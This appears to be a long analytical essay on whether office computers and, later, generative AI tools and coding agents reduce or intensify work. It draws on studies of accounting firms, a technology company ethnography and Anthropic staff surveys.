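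Competition also used up some of the benefit of computers. American Hospital Supply put ordering terminals in its customers' purchasing departments, and its sales rose from $915 million in 1974 to $3.4 billion in 1984. Its gross profit stayed at 34% of sales and its operating expenses at 25%. The company grew without becoming more efficient by these measures, and part of its growth was business that its rivals lost. Banks had a similar experience with cash machines. Customers made smaller, more frequent withdrawals, competitors soon had machines of their own, and no bank could charge much for them, so the benefit went to customers.

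Computers in one organisation also made work for another. When hospitals and doctors computerised their billing in the early 1970s, insurers began receiving many more duplicate bills and had to computerise to catch them. Employers who bought health insurance then asked for breakdowns of what each dollar had paid for. Insurers had never supplied these on paper, and those that still couldn't supply them began losing clients.

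### 116 applications added, three dropped

If computers mainly saved labour, the firms that bought more of them should have had fewer staff afterwards, or at least more sales per worker. Gimlin and Rule (1996), in *Computing and Social Change*, tested this on workplaces in greater New York, from a one-person business to one with 1,011 employees. Interviewers visited 184 of them between 1985 and 1987 and reached 97 again by telephone in 1993 and 1994. Gimlin and Rule had staffing and sales data for 66 after excluding firms that had merged, changed drastically or had missing figures.

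The study counted each workplace's separate applications, meaning areas of work with their own software and data. It also counted how many of 46 listed activities, from payroll to appointments, were computerised. The average workplace went from 2.6 applications to 4.1, and from about 9 computerised activities to 14.

Computing did not help predict how many people a firm employed in 1993. A model that included computing explained 91% of the variation in staff numbers, compared with 90% for one that left it out. For sales per worker, the figures were 50% and 48%. Computing also had no detectable effect on the number of clerical, technical, managerial or sales workers.

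In the second round, however, 78% of managers said they would need at least one more employee without computers. Both findings can be right, because a manager answering that question is imagining current paperwork done by hand, and much of that paperwork might not exist without the computer.

These results agree with Attewell's but are probably not independent of them. Attewell and Rule held the research grant for the first round of interviews, and the 187 New York firms in Attewell's figures are likely to be nearly the same as those interviewed in that round. The sample of 66 workplaces is also small enough that the study could have missed a cut in staff of a few per cent due to computing, and a count of applications does not measure how much people used them. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, whom Gimlin and Rule cite, studied 380 large firms between 1987 and 1991 and found that computers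 contributed substantially to output.

The interviews are more informative about where the time went. At a wholesaler that supplied grocery stores, 44 sales representatives used to telephone their orders to five clerks. The company spent about $60,000 on hand-held computers and office equipment, and the representatives began sending orders by modem. Errors fell by 40%, and drivers had their instructions at 6:30 a.m. instead of 10:00. The company eliminated three of the five clerical jobs, whose combined annual pay was more than the cost of the equipment.

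After a building contractor bought a word processor, its secretaries spent less time hunting for misfiled papers, but the firm sent no more letters than before. The owner said the secretaries probably just had more leisure at the office, which they spent reading newspapers or making personal calls. This on-the-job leisure depended on an owner who knew about it and didn't mind.

The same contractor had bought construction scheduling software because its public-sector clients required it. The software was useless at first, since the jobs were simple enough to plan in one's head. Later the firm won larger contracts and hired a civil engineer solely to run the software, and by then the owner would have kept it even if no client had asked. A study of the firm would therefore have found wasted money in 1985 but a new job in 1993.

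Between the two rounds, the workplaces added 116 applications and dropped three. If managers had been checking whether each one paid for itself, they should have found more failures. Gimlin and Rule conclude that firms often bought computers because everyone regarded it as the modern thing to do, and then had no good way to tell whether the computers had saved anything.

### What employers asked of support staff

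Office and administrative support, which includes secretaries, clerks and bookkeepers, provided about 17% of American jobs at its peak in 1980. By 2019 its share had fallen back to the level of the 1950s, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022). Dillender and Forsythe studied the jobs that remained, using more than eight million online advertisements for support staff from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016, long after the first wave of personal computers. For each advertisement, they counted the kinds of software mentioned, such as spreadsheets or databases, and recorded the education, experience and tasks listed.

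Because the advertisements name the employer, the place and the job title, Dillender and Forsythe could follow one position over time. When an employer asked for one more kind of software in the same job, it also asked for about six weeks' more experience and was more likely to want a degree. They also looked at employers that had mentioned no software for support staff in 2007 or 2010. These employers began asking for more education a little before they first asked for software, but most of the increase came in the year they first asked for it. The earlier rise means the software may not have been the only cause. Some employers may have found better-educated applicants first, then bought the software because they had someone to use it.

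The list of tasks also grew. Advertisements that mentioned more software listed more legal, accounting and personnel work, and more writing, research and management. They listed no less typing, copying or record-keeping, but they listed fewer physical chores, such as cleaning and moving materials, and fewer sales and marketing tasks. One extra kind of software was associated with a 28% increase in tasks typical of mostly male graduate occupations, and the association held when Dillender and Forsythe compared advertisements for the same job at the same employer.

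This is good evidence of role expansion but weak evidence about intensification. An advertisement does not show how many hours each task takes, and since online advertisements have no space limit, an employer can leave "typing" on the list even after it has shrunk to ten minutes a day. Dillender and Forsythe do give a reason to expect fuller days. When software takes over a third of a secretary's work, the employer can't easily cut the job to two-thirds time, so it looks for other tasks to fill the week.

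In the 1980s, the professionals Sassone studied were taking on support work, whereas here support staff were taking on professional work. Both can happen in one office when most of the secretaries have gone. For example, the marketing manager might make her own charts, while the one remaining assistant has a degree and prepares the budget.

To estimate the effects on pay and employment, Dillender and Forsythe compared commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. Employers may buy software when business is good, and good business also raises pay, so comparing areas by their actual software use would mislead. They instead predicted each area's software use from its mix of industries in 2000 and from how much software employers elsewhere asked for in each occupation. For example, an area with many insurance offices in 2000 would have a larger predicted increase than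 one with many farms. The table shows the estimated effects of a one-standard-deviation rise in software use, where the standard deviation measures how much areas differed in 2007.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Support jobs as a share of all jobs | down 0.9 to 1.1 percentage points |
| Share of support staff with a degree | up 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points |
| Annual pay of support staff with a degree | up 3.4% to 3.8% |
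| Annual pay of support staff without a degree | down 1.8%, but not clearly different from zero |
| Annual pay of other workers with a degree | down about 1% |
| Annual pay of other workers without a degree | down about 4% |
| Share of the working-age population in work | up about 1 percentage point |

The share of support jobs fell by about 7%, which is a large drop. Total employment still rose, mostly among women with degrees. A secretary without a degree could face both fewer support jobs and falling pay in the other jobs she might take.

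The method assumes that areas with many banks and insurers had no other reason to develop differently after 2007, which is a strong assumption because the period includes a financial crisis. Dillender and Forsythe got similar results when they used the 1970 industry mix and when they left out the largest cities, so the pattern is probably real, though its size is less certain. The pay figures are annual, so some of the rise for graduates could come from longer hours.

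### Longer hours and harder work

American men worked long weeks more often as computers spread through offices. Kuhn and Lozano (2005), in *The Expanding Workweek?*, used a national household survey to study employed men aged 25 to 64. The share who usually worked 50 hours or more rose from 14.7% in 1980 to 18.5% in 2001, after declining for most of the century before 1970. Among full-time salaried men it rose from 22.7% to 32.2%, and among those paid by the hour only from 7.3% to 9.4%. Long weeks became much more common among the best-paid fifth of men and less common among the worst-paid fifth.

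These are the people who got personal computers in the 1980s, when most of the increase occurred. That overlap alone does not show that computers caused the increase.

The shift from clerks to managers explains little of the increase in long working hours. Kuhn and Lozano divided men into 315 occupations and calculated that if only the mix of occupations had changed between the early 1980s and the early 2000s, the share working long hours would have risen from 16.3% to 17.0%. It actually rose to 20.4%, so most of the increase happened within occupations.

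They themselves attribute the longer hours to pay. In the early 1980s, a salaried man who worked 55 hours a week earned 10.5% more than a similar man in the same occupation who worked 40. By the early 2000s, he earned 24.5% more. This premium was still small for 37.5% more hours, but it had more than doubled. Pay for a 40-hour week hardly changed, so men had a stronger reason to work long hours and no extra income that might have led them to work less.

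Kuhn and Lozano acknowledge that the groups of men whose reward for long hours grew most were not reliably the ones who lengthened their weeks most. Long weeks became more common more consistently where pay gaps widened among men in the same occupation who worked the same hours. Kuhn and Lozano interpret these gaps as the difference in pay between one job and the next one up, so a wider gap gives men more reason to work hard for a promotion. Computers may have helped to widen pay gaps, and if so, they could have lengthened hours indirectly.

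Kuhn and Lozano did not test whether men who used computers worked longer than men who didn't. In a later version of the study, they ruled out working from home over the internet as an explanation for longer hours. The managers who took their spreadsheet proposals home in the 1980s did not need the internet, so that result doesn't count against Attewell's account. But the effects of the proposals and the pay incentives are hard to separate, because a manager who wants a promotion has a good reason to add pie charts to a proposal.

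In Britain, Green's surveys showed effort rising in the 1990s while average hours fell, so any effect of computers there is more likely to have come through a faster pace than through longer hours. Software that brings up the next case as soon as a clerk closes the last one removes the short pauses between cases, and software that counts cases lets a manager see which clerks are slow. The manager still decides whether to set a higher target. The share of workers reporting very hard work rose twice as much in the public sector as in the private sector, although computers were spreading in both. Budgets, targets or other pressure from management probably explain at least that difference. Estimating how much of the rest came from computers would require comparing effort ratings from people in similar jobs under similar managers, some with computers and some without.

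## Generative AI in accounting firms

Researchers started too late to record how VisiCalc changed accountants' working weeks, but they began studying accountants who use generative AI much sooner. In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), Choi of Stanford and Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and again in March 2025. They also analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms through a partnership with a company that sells AI accounting software. Their best-known figures come from the 2025 working paper, and the Journal of Accounting Research published a later version in 2026.

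### What the software does and what it leaves to the accountant

According to Choi and Xie's early outline of the project, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, the software mainly classifies transactions, records accruals and reconciles accounts. Classifying means choosing the right account for each payment, such as deciding whether the $480 a client spent at an office-supply shop was for stationery or equipment. An accrual puts a cost in the month it belongs to, so March's electricity goes into March's books even if the bill arrives in April. Reconciling means matching the books against another record, such as a bank statement, and explaining any differences.

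Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting* describes software that uses a language model to suggest entries and gives each suggestion a confidence score. The accountant accepts or corrects the suggestion, deals with unusual cases and talks to the client.

More experienced accountants used AI more for easy tasks and less for hard ones. Accountants with one standard deviation more experience used it 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). They also stepped in more often when the AI's confidence score was low. Murray (2025) writes in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions the AI had marked as uncertain.

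The experienced accountants' caution about accruals looks sensible. In July, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 160 tasks from the month-end accounts of ten invented companies. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the requirements set by accounting experts, but only 51.0% on schedules and accruals, the hardest category. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts. Newer models may well do better, but an accountant who can't predict which answers will be wrong has to check all of them.

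### Can 55% more clients fit into the same week?

According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*, the surveyed accountants described three consecutive working weeks, including the clients they saw, the hours they billed and how they divided their time. The workload figures come from these answers, while the figures on the monthly close and on detail come from the 79 firms' records.

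| Measure | AI users compared with non-users | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more | Survey |
| Billable hours | 21% more | Survey |
| Share of working time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points lower | Survey |
| Time to close the month's books | 7.5 days shorter | Firm records |
| Number of accounts used to sort transactions | 12% higher | Firm records |

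The time saved on data entry is far too small to explain the extra clients. In a 40-hour week, 8.5 percentage points is about 3.4 hours. An accountant who spent all of it on more clients, with the same hours per client as before, could take on about 9% more. But the heavy AI users also reported spending more of their time on client communication and quality assurance, which took up much of the time saved.

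If billable hours are 21% higher and the number of clients is 55% higher, as in the survey, then by the formula H = tQ, billable time per client is about 22% lower. That makes e about 1.8, well above the 0.98 implied by Attewell's figures for office computers. If AI caused the whole difference, it increased the number of clients proportionally more than it cut the time each one needed, as the spreadsheet comparison predicts.

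However, CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* reports that AI users and non-users did not differ significantly in their number of unique clients. AI users may have worked on the same clients more often, which would reconcile this with the 55%. For example, if two accountants each have 20 clients, one might work on ten of them in a typical week and the other on 15 or 16. The second works on each client more often without gaining any new ones, much as executives in the 1980s moved from quarterly updates to monthly ones, but also has to keep more clients' affairs in mind at once. Choi told Murray that "AI helps with multitasking", because it does much of the preparation for each client. That could make a week with 16 clients feel no harder than one with ten, or it could make the week more fragmented.

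Billable hours don't settle the question either, since they include only time charged to clients. An accountant who bills 25 hours of a 40-hour week and then bills 21% more reaches about 30. The extra five hours could replace internal meetings or filing, leaving the total unchanged. Only an accountant who already billed more than 33 hours would have to work past 40. Choi and Xie write that AI "helps convert previously non-productive time into client-facing work", in a passage quoted by CFO Dive. This counts as work intensification if the accountant used to spend that time on short pauses between tasks, but not if client work has only replaced paperwork.

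When Choi and Xie registered their study, they listed the number of clients, the allocation of working hours, satisfaction and retention among its outcomes, but not total hours, stress or pace. Their estimate of about 3.5 hours saved assumes a standard 40-hour week, which is doubtful for March, when many American accountants are in their busy season. NYSSCPA's *Busy Season Is the Most Stressful for Mid-Career Pros* reports a survey of 110 tax and audit professionals about the 2025 season. Almost 80% worked more than 51 hours a week, and 54.6% called the season somewhat or extremely stressful. In a 55-hour week, the same 8.5 percentage points would come to nearly five hours, and the accountant could still be exhausted.

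Choi and Xie count quality assurance as higher-value work, but quality assurance includes reviewing the software's doubtful suggestions. According to Resourceful Finance Pro, one respondent said that AI cuts routine work but "requires constant review and validation". Some of the time that moved from data entry to higher-value work may therefore have gone into checking data that accountants used to enter by hand.

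The faster close is better evidence than the survey answers because it comes from records. Firms without AI took about 21.6 days after the end of a month to finish that month's books, and firms with AI took about 14. But these are calendar days, and many of them can pass while accountants wait for a missing invoice or a client's reply. If the software sorts transactions as they arrive, accountants may have less to do at month-end and a calmer close, unless the firm moves the deadline earlier.

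Firms using AI put some of the benefit into better records, splitting broad categories such as payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. Clients get a more informative report, but someone also has more lines to review.

### Busy accountants may be the ones who buy AI

Accountants with too many clients have good reason to try a tool that promises to save time, so the AI users might have been busier than the others before they started using it. In that case, part of the 55% difference would exist without AI. Choi and Xie acknowledge in their registration that firms chose whether to use AI, so they planned an experiment in which about 300 accountants would do set tasks with or without it. In a pilot, the accountants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. The experiment can show that the tool works, but not how many more clients employers assign to accountants who use it.

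The respondents were also unusual, since nine worked for the partner firm and nearly all the others used its software. Satisfied customers may be more enthusiastic about AI than accountants in general. It is also unclear who counts as a non-user. About 38% had made AI part of their regular work, and MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that around 10% had never experimented with it. Some supposed non-users may have accepted AI suggestions inside their accounting software without thinking of it as AI, which would make the comparison with users less clear.

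A majority expected AI to increase their job satisfaction, including their work-life balance. These were early hopes, and later survey results on workloads are less positive.

### An hour a day saved, and little relief

Two 2026 surveys of accountants come from companies that sell software to accounting firms, so their estimates of time savings are probably too high. In Karbon Magazine's *AI is giving accountants back 1 hour a day*, 593 accounting professionals reported saving about 60 minutes a day on average. Yet only 18% said AI had improved their workload and satisfaction over the past year. Financial Cents' *The State of AI in Accounting & Bookkeeping 2026*, a survey of 486 people in mostly small North American firms, found smaller savings. About 62% of AI users saved three hours a week or less, including 7% who had saved nothing yet.

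According to Karbon Magazine, time savings don't bring equal relief because firms take on new clients and offer more services when a process gets faster. Owners in the Financial Cents survey had similar plans, with 43% choosing doing more with the same team as their top priority for AI and only 6% choosing profitability. Among AI users of all ranks, 52% agreed that AI let their firm serve more clients without adding staff.

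Whether staff then work harder depends on how much work the owner adds. An accountant who saves two hours in a 40-hour week has room for about 5% more clients. If the owner assigns 10% more, the work takes almost 42 hours, unless the accountant speeds up. An owner who overestimates the savings could easily assign too much, and owners see less of the checking than their staff do. In the Karbon survey, firm leaders were the most optimistic group, while scepticism grew most among the accountants and bookkeepers who use AI for technical work.

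Only 19% of AI users in the Financial Cents survey trusted AI output enough to use it with limited review. Among the senior accountants, bookkeepers and other staff who did the technical work, 5% let AI handle routine tasks with only a spot-check. One operations manager used to categorise and reconcile transactions but now builds and supervises the system that makes the first attempt. "My job is making sure it's not lying to me," the manager told Financial Cents, describing this role expansion as less grunt work and more judgement.

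Time spent working around other software can also offset the time AI saves. The Woodard Report's *What the 2026 Accountant Tech Survey Reveals About Practice Capacity* (2026) describes a survey by Intuit, the maker of QuickBooks, which found that accountants lost about five hours a week to moving, re-entering or reconciling information between programs. That is as much time as Karbon's respondents said AI saved them. In the Financial Cents survey, 41% of respondents said their biggest obstacle to getting more from AI was finding time to learn it and set it up.

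A commentator in Accounting Today's *Tech spending outpaces people spending as firms adopt AI* said that firms using AI seem to need fewer hours to deliver results to clients. Their staff could still work longer weeks if the firms deliver more results. A firm that charges by the hour loses revenue when it finishes sooner, so it has a strong reason to find more hours to bill. If it charges a fixed fee instead, it can let its staff work less without losing revenue, although it can also make more money by giving them another client. Brandon Allfrey of CPA.com, a technology company for the accounting profession, warned firms against using the savings to "try to just do more work", according to CPA Trendlines' *Accountants Race to Tame AI before AI Outruns the Practice*.

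### More jobs in accounting firms, but few for accountants

American accounting firms have kept growing, though mostly by hiring people who are not accountants. CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted* reports that employment in these firms rose by 88,100 jobs, or 8.8%, between 2021 and 2025. Accountants and auditors accounted for 3,930 of those jobs, a rise of 1.2%, and the number of tax preparers fell by 8.6%. This looks different from the reported boom in accountants after 1980, but AI can't be the whole explanation, because the period began before ChatGPT's release and firms struggled to find qualified accountants for much of it.

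Official projections are closer to the spreadsheet pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* forecasts 5% growth in the occupation between 2024 and 2034, from about 1.58 million jobs. The Bureau's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* forecasts that clerk jobs will fall by 6%, or 85,600, between 2025 and 2035, because software lets fewer people do the same work. The Bureau expects the remaining clerks to spend less time entering data and more time analysing clients' books and advising on them. Accountants moved into that kind of work when spreadsheets took over their arithmetic, so the two occupations may increasingly compete for it.

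Beginners have the most to lose if firms automate entry-level work. One owner told Financial Cents that they now consider how to automate a task before training anyone to do it. Among respondents with less than two years in the profession, 34% worried that AI could reduce the need for their role, compared with 16% of those with more than 20 years. Several people also worried that new accountants would no longer learn the basics by coding transactions. A firm that stops training juniors saves their wages now, but it will later have fewer people who can tell when a confident-sounding AI suggestion is wrong, and each of them will have more to check.

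## An eight-month study of one technology company

Owners of accounting firms often fill the time AI saves by taking on more clients. At the technology company that Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied, employees added much of the extra work themselves, often without being asked. Ranganathan and Ye's February 2026 article in Harvard Business Review is the main source of the claim that AI intensifies work.

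### Two days a week on site

The article does not name the company, which is American and had about 200 employees. According to Tech Brew (2026), the company gave staff subscriptions to AI tools and let them work out how to use them. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that the researchers spent two days a week there from April to December 2025, which comes to roughly 70 days. Ye told Counts that she sat in on meetings, watched how people moved between tasks and tools, and did more than 40 interviews. She asked people to describe their work, what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before, how they divided their time and how they felt at the end of the day.

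This kind of research, called ethnography, is well suited to finding the small pauses that Green called porosity. Payroll records don't show whether an engineer typed a prompt during lunch. Ye says she began without a hypothesis about whether AI reduces work, so she probably didn't go looking for overwork. But she noticed the pattern only as the study went on, and people had to recall what their work was like before AI.

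### Wider jobs, shorter breaks and more open tasks

Product managers, who decide what a piece of software should do, began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. ACS, the Australian professional body for computing, reports that they often got feedback from AI rather than colleagues, and that many of these projects began as "just trying things". Some employees ended up doing work that might otherwise have justified a new hire. Their roles expanded much like that of the insurance executive who built his own VisiCalc model.

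Work also spread into breaks. People sent prompts during lunch, before meetings, while they waited for something to load, or just before they left their desks, so that the AI could work on the task while they were away. Each prompt took so little effort that it rarely felt like work. Ten one-minute prompts take only ten minutes, but a person who spreads them over a lunch hour never stops thinking about the job for long. Some employees said their breaks had become less refreshing.

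Work intensified most clearly when employees ran several tasks at once. Some engineers wrote code by hand while AI wrote another version of it. Others ran several AI agents in parallel, or returned to long-postponed tasks because AI could handle them in the background. Employees said it was like having a "partner", but they had to keep checking its output and keep track of each task, and they described a sense of "always juggling".

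The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recognised this from his own work. He often has two or three projects going at once and gets a great deal done, but after an hour or two he has almost no mental energy left for the day. He also knows people who lose sleep because they can't resist "just one more prompt", which sounds a lot like the obsession a spreadsheet user described to Levy in 1984. A developer who stops work when he is exhausted could have a shorter but much harder day than before.

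Ye noticed a similar contrast in how people talked. They spoke of momentum when describing prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier and found it harder to switch off. A survey only about whether people enjoyed using AI would have missed this.

### How speed raises expectations

Ranganathan and Ye, quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI*, think these changes reinforce one another. In their account, AI speeds up some tasks, so people expect the work sooner. Workers rely on AI more to keep up, and because they use it for more things, they try a wider range of tasks. That gives them more work and packs it more tightly into the day.

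Suppose a designer uses AI to deliver prototypes in one day instead of three. Colleagues come to expect that speed, so the designer can't easily go back to working without AI. The designer then uses AI to write some of the code as well, and colleagues soon expect prototypes that work.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*, reports that employees felt implicit pressure as they found that everyone was doing more. Nobody had set a higher target. Ye told Counts that extra effort could become the normal standard, much as Frankston had noticed with spreadsheets.

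The cycle can start only if other people notice the speed. An executive at another company found that employees were hiding how much time AI saved them, as Gottheil's accountant did. They wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. The anecdote comes from interviews by the AI company Anthropic, as retold in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Hiding saved time may get harder, since some supervisors in the same interviews used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to ask staff immediately why they had slowed down.

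The cycle could also level off. If each extra hour of work raised expectations enough to add another half-hour, an initial four extra hours a week would grow to eight and stop there. Ranganathan and Ye don't give a figure for this effect, and eight months may be too short to see where workloads settle.

Better tools could also explain why employees took on more work. AI tools improved a lot during 2025, so employees might have taken on more each month even if nobody's expectations had changed. Records of deadlines would help to separate this explanation from theirs. If deadlines got shorter after output rose, that would support the cycle they describe.

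A survey of public-sector workers in several countries, reported in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), suggests that the first step of the cycle often doesn't happen. Around 80% of AI users said AI had made them more productive, but only around 30% said it had increased how much people expected of them. In South Africa, more than half reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20% in the UK, the EU and the United States. Around 40% of users in those three regions said AI had changed the scope of their daily work, so at least half of the users whose work had changed did not report higher expectations. The question covered any change in scope, though, so some of those jobs may have become narrower. Government offices also rarely compete for customers, so the pressure may well be stronger at a technology company.

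### Code that somebody else has to check

Product managers began "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI system and letting it write the code. Engineers had to review and correct this code, and they also coached the colleagues who had produced it and helped to finish incomplete projects. ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it* reports that this added to already heavy workloads.

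Managers who did their own typing in the 1980s took work away from secretaries. A product manager who writes code may take some work away from engineers, but also gives them new work.

Whether the engineers have more to do depends on how much code their colleagues write. Suppose a small change to a program used to take an engineer three hours. Now a product manager makes it with AI in an hour, and the engineer spends another hour reviewing it.

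| | Changes a week | Product manager's hours | Engineer's hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| With AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| With AI | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

At one change a week, the engineer saves two hours. At four, the engineer has more work than before, although each change takes a third of the time it used to. In terms of the formula H = tQ, e is about 1.3 for the engineer. The product manager decides how many changes to make but doesn't spend time reviewing them. The office workers in Attewell's firms were in a similar position when they used computer support that another department paid for.

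Other companies have had the same trouble. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use its model Claude. According to Huxiu, some heavy users sent their IT departments seven pages of AI-written instructions at a time, which people called "Claude grenades". Others used Claude to email the whole company, and a message that took seconds to send could take a colleague more than ten minutes to understand. At one large law firm, the operations director planned to vibe-code a dashboard for tracking recruitment but gave up after working out what it would involve. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate complaints about its own product, so these accounts are probably fair, though they don't show how common the problem is.

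A company that counts only what the product manager produces will overestimate the gain, because it leaves out the time engineers spend on review. That time can also make the engineers seem to have slowed down.

### Hours, comparison groups and enthusiasts

The study is good evidence that AI can intensify work even when nobody has to use it, because one well-observed workplace is enough to show that this is possible. The study is much weaker evidence of how often this happens or how large the effect is.

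The researchers do not seem to have logged anyone's hours. ITPro says that employees "worked longer hours", but Ranganathan and Ye wrote that employees "extended work into more hours of the day", which could mean that they spread their work over a longer day rather than worked more hours. One employee told the researchers that "you just work the same amount or even more". That is good reason to doubt that AI shortened this person's week, but it doesn't show that the company's average week got longer. Activity logs from elsewhere show a longer time between the start and end of the workday among AI users, although Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) points out that people with long days may be more likely to adopt AI.

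The study does not seem to have had a comparison group either, so it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that happened at the company between April and December. A big product launch would also have made people work through lunch. So would fear of losing a job, since worried employees may use a voluntary tool at lunch to look productive. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* notes that companies often introduce AI after layoffs and expect the remaining staff to do more with less.

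Microsoft ran a trial that did have a comparison group. Between September 2023 and October 2024, workers at 66 large firms were randomly chosen to get Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. According to *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), workers who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, or 31% less. They finished documents moderately faster, and their time in meetings did not change significantly. Copilot mostly changed things that workers could change on their own, as AI did at Ranganathan and Ye's company, where workers could send a prompt at lunch without permission. But the trial used a much weaker tool than today's agents, and the drop in email time doesn't show whether people rested or took on other work.

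A good experiment would give AI tools to some companies, or to teams that rarely work together, and withhold them from others for a few months. It would record hours, pauses and time spent reviewing other people's work. Giving AI to half the staff at the technology company would have worked less well, because engineers without it would still have had to review code from product managers who had it. Their workload would have risen too, so comparing the two groups would have understated how much AI intensified work, or might even have made AI appear to ease it.

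The company was also unusual in that its staff had subscriptions, freedom to experiment and many tasks that AI could already help with. In early 2026, only about 12% of American workers used AI at work every day, according to a Gallup figure that Tech Brew cites. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow", because workers in many occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish*, someone at a startup who hopes to get rich from its shares might welcome the extra work, but a hospital receptionist probably would not.

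This could bias the result in either direction. Reluctant users are less likely to send prompts in the evening, so the effects could be smaller in an ordinary office. But an employer that requires AI and raises targets at the same time could intensify work more than these employees did on their own.

Ranganathan and Ye described their research as in progress, and they do not seem to have published a fuller paper since. No one appears to have repeated the study with a comparison group. Later studies of software workers support parts of it. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one interviewee said that "now you can do more, so you feel like you need to do more". The interviewee also had to read the AI's output line by line because they were accountable for it. This accountability creates pressure separate from colleagues' expectations,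 and it would remain even if nobody wanted the work sooner.

Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *The Illusion of Relief*. They surveyed 44 software practitioners at nine organisations, who reported saving time but also spending effort on prompting, checking and correcting. The researchers concluded that AI had moved mental work towards oversight, but they could not tell whether the total had gone up or down.

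### Pauses, batches and conversation

Ranganathan and Ye want companies to develop an "AI practice", meaning shared habits for when and how to use AI. Ye gave Counts some examples. Before a major decision, a team would pause briefly to hear a counterargument or ask how the choice serves the organisation's goals. Teams would handle non-urgent AI output in batches instead of reacting to each result as it arrives, and would protect periods of uninterrupted work. They would also set aside time to talk to one another, so that people don't spend the whole day alone with their tools.

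Batching is probably the most useful of these, because it directly reduces the task switching that employees complained about. The pauses are less relevant to tiredness than ITPro suggests when it describes them as a way to make sure staff get a break. In Ye's examples they are for making better decisions, and spending five minutes on a counterargument isn't rest.

Some evidence suggests that managers can help. Fortune (2026) reports a study in which workers had less "brain fry", or mental exhaustion from using AI, when their managers gave them training and support. Those managers may also be better at keeping workloads reasonable, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

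Tech Brew doubts that companies will slow down voluntarily when they are getting more work for the same pay. Managers at a company that did want to slow down would have to agree on deadlines and on who does which tasks, and count review as part of engineers' workload before letting everyone else write code. Protecting people's mornings and batching notifications would not be enough, because a designer whose colleagues now expect a prototype in one day instead of three would still have only one day to make it.

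## Engineers and scientists using AI agents

An AI agent working on software edits files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours. The engineer's work then shifts to instructing the agent and checking the result. Before the agent starts, the engineer has to specify what the program should do, what the agent must leave alone and how to tell whether the program works. While the agent is working, somebody has to notice if it goes off course.

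Whether AI agents make the day easier depends largely on how long it takes to check the work compared with doing it. A chart that takes an hour to program takes a minute to check. A change to the code that handles passwords may take longer to check than to write, because the engineer has to work out why unfamiliar code does what it does.

Whether agents intensify work also depends on what the engineer does while they run. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes at a time and each result takes 5 minutes to check. An engineer with one agent is free for 20 minutes in every 25, but an engineer with five agents is always checking results. If a better model can work for 45 minutes at a time, the engineer with five agents is free half the time. Starting another five agents fills that time. The engineer still checks 12 results an hour but now has ten tasks to keep in mind instead of five. Willison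 felt drained after an hour or two with only two or three projects.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of work with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August of that year. On average, staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive.

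They also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Together, the two averages imply that about 16% of all their work was new, or some six hours of a 40-hour week if they measured work by time. The new work included data dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. Some of it was fixing "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly organised code. These fixes made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks.

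For almost every kind of task, Anthropic's staff reported spending somewhat less time and producing a good deal more. In terms of H = tQ, this puts e a little below 1, close to the 0.98 that Attewell's figures imply for office computers. The comparison is rough because staff picked points on a rating scale and did not time themselves. Anthropic could not tell how they used the time they saved, which might have gone to doing more engineering, reviewing more of Claude's output or leaving work earlier.

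The averages also combine people who spent more time on tasks with Claude for different reasons. Some spent much more time, mostly because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written. Others spent longer because they kept working on problems they would once have abandoned, or tested their work more thoroughly. Both groups would appear in the survey as slowed down by AI, though it probably made the day worse for the first group and better for the second.

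More than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude. One person estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70% of their job, and some constantly had several copies of Claude running.

The transcripts show people stepping in less often during each session:

| Average per Claude Code transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
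| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Messages from the human | 6.2 | 4.1 |
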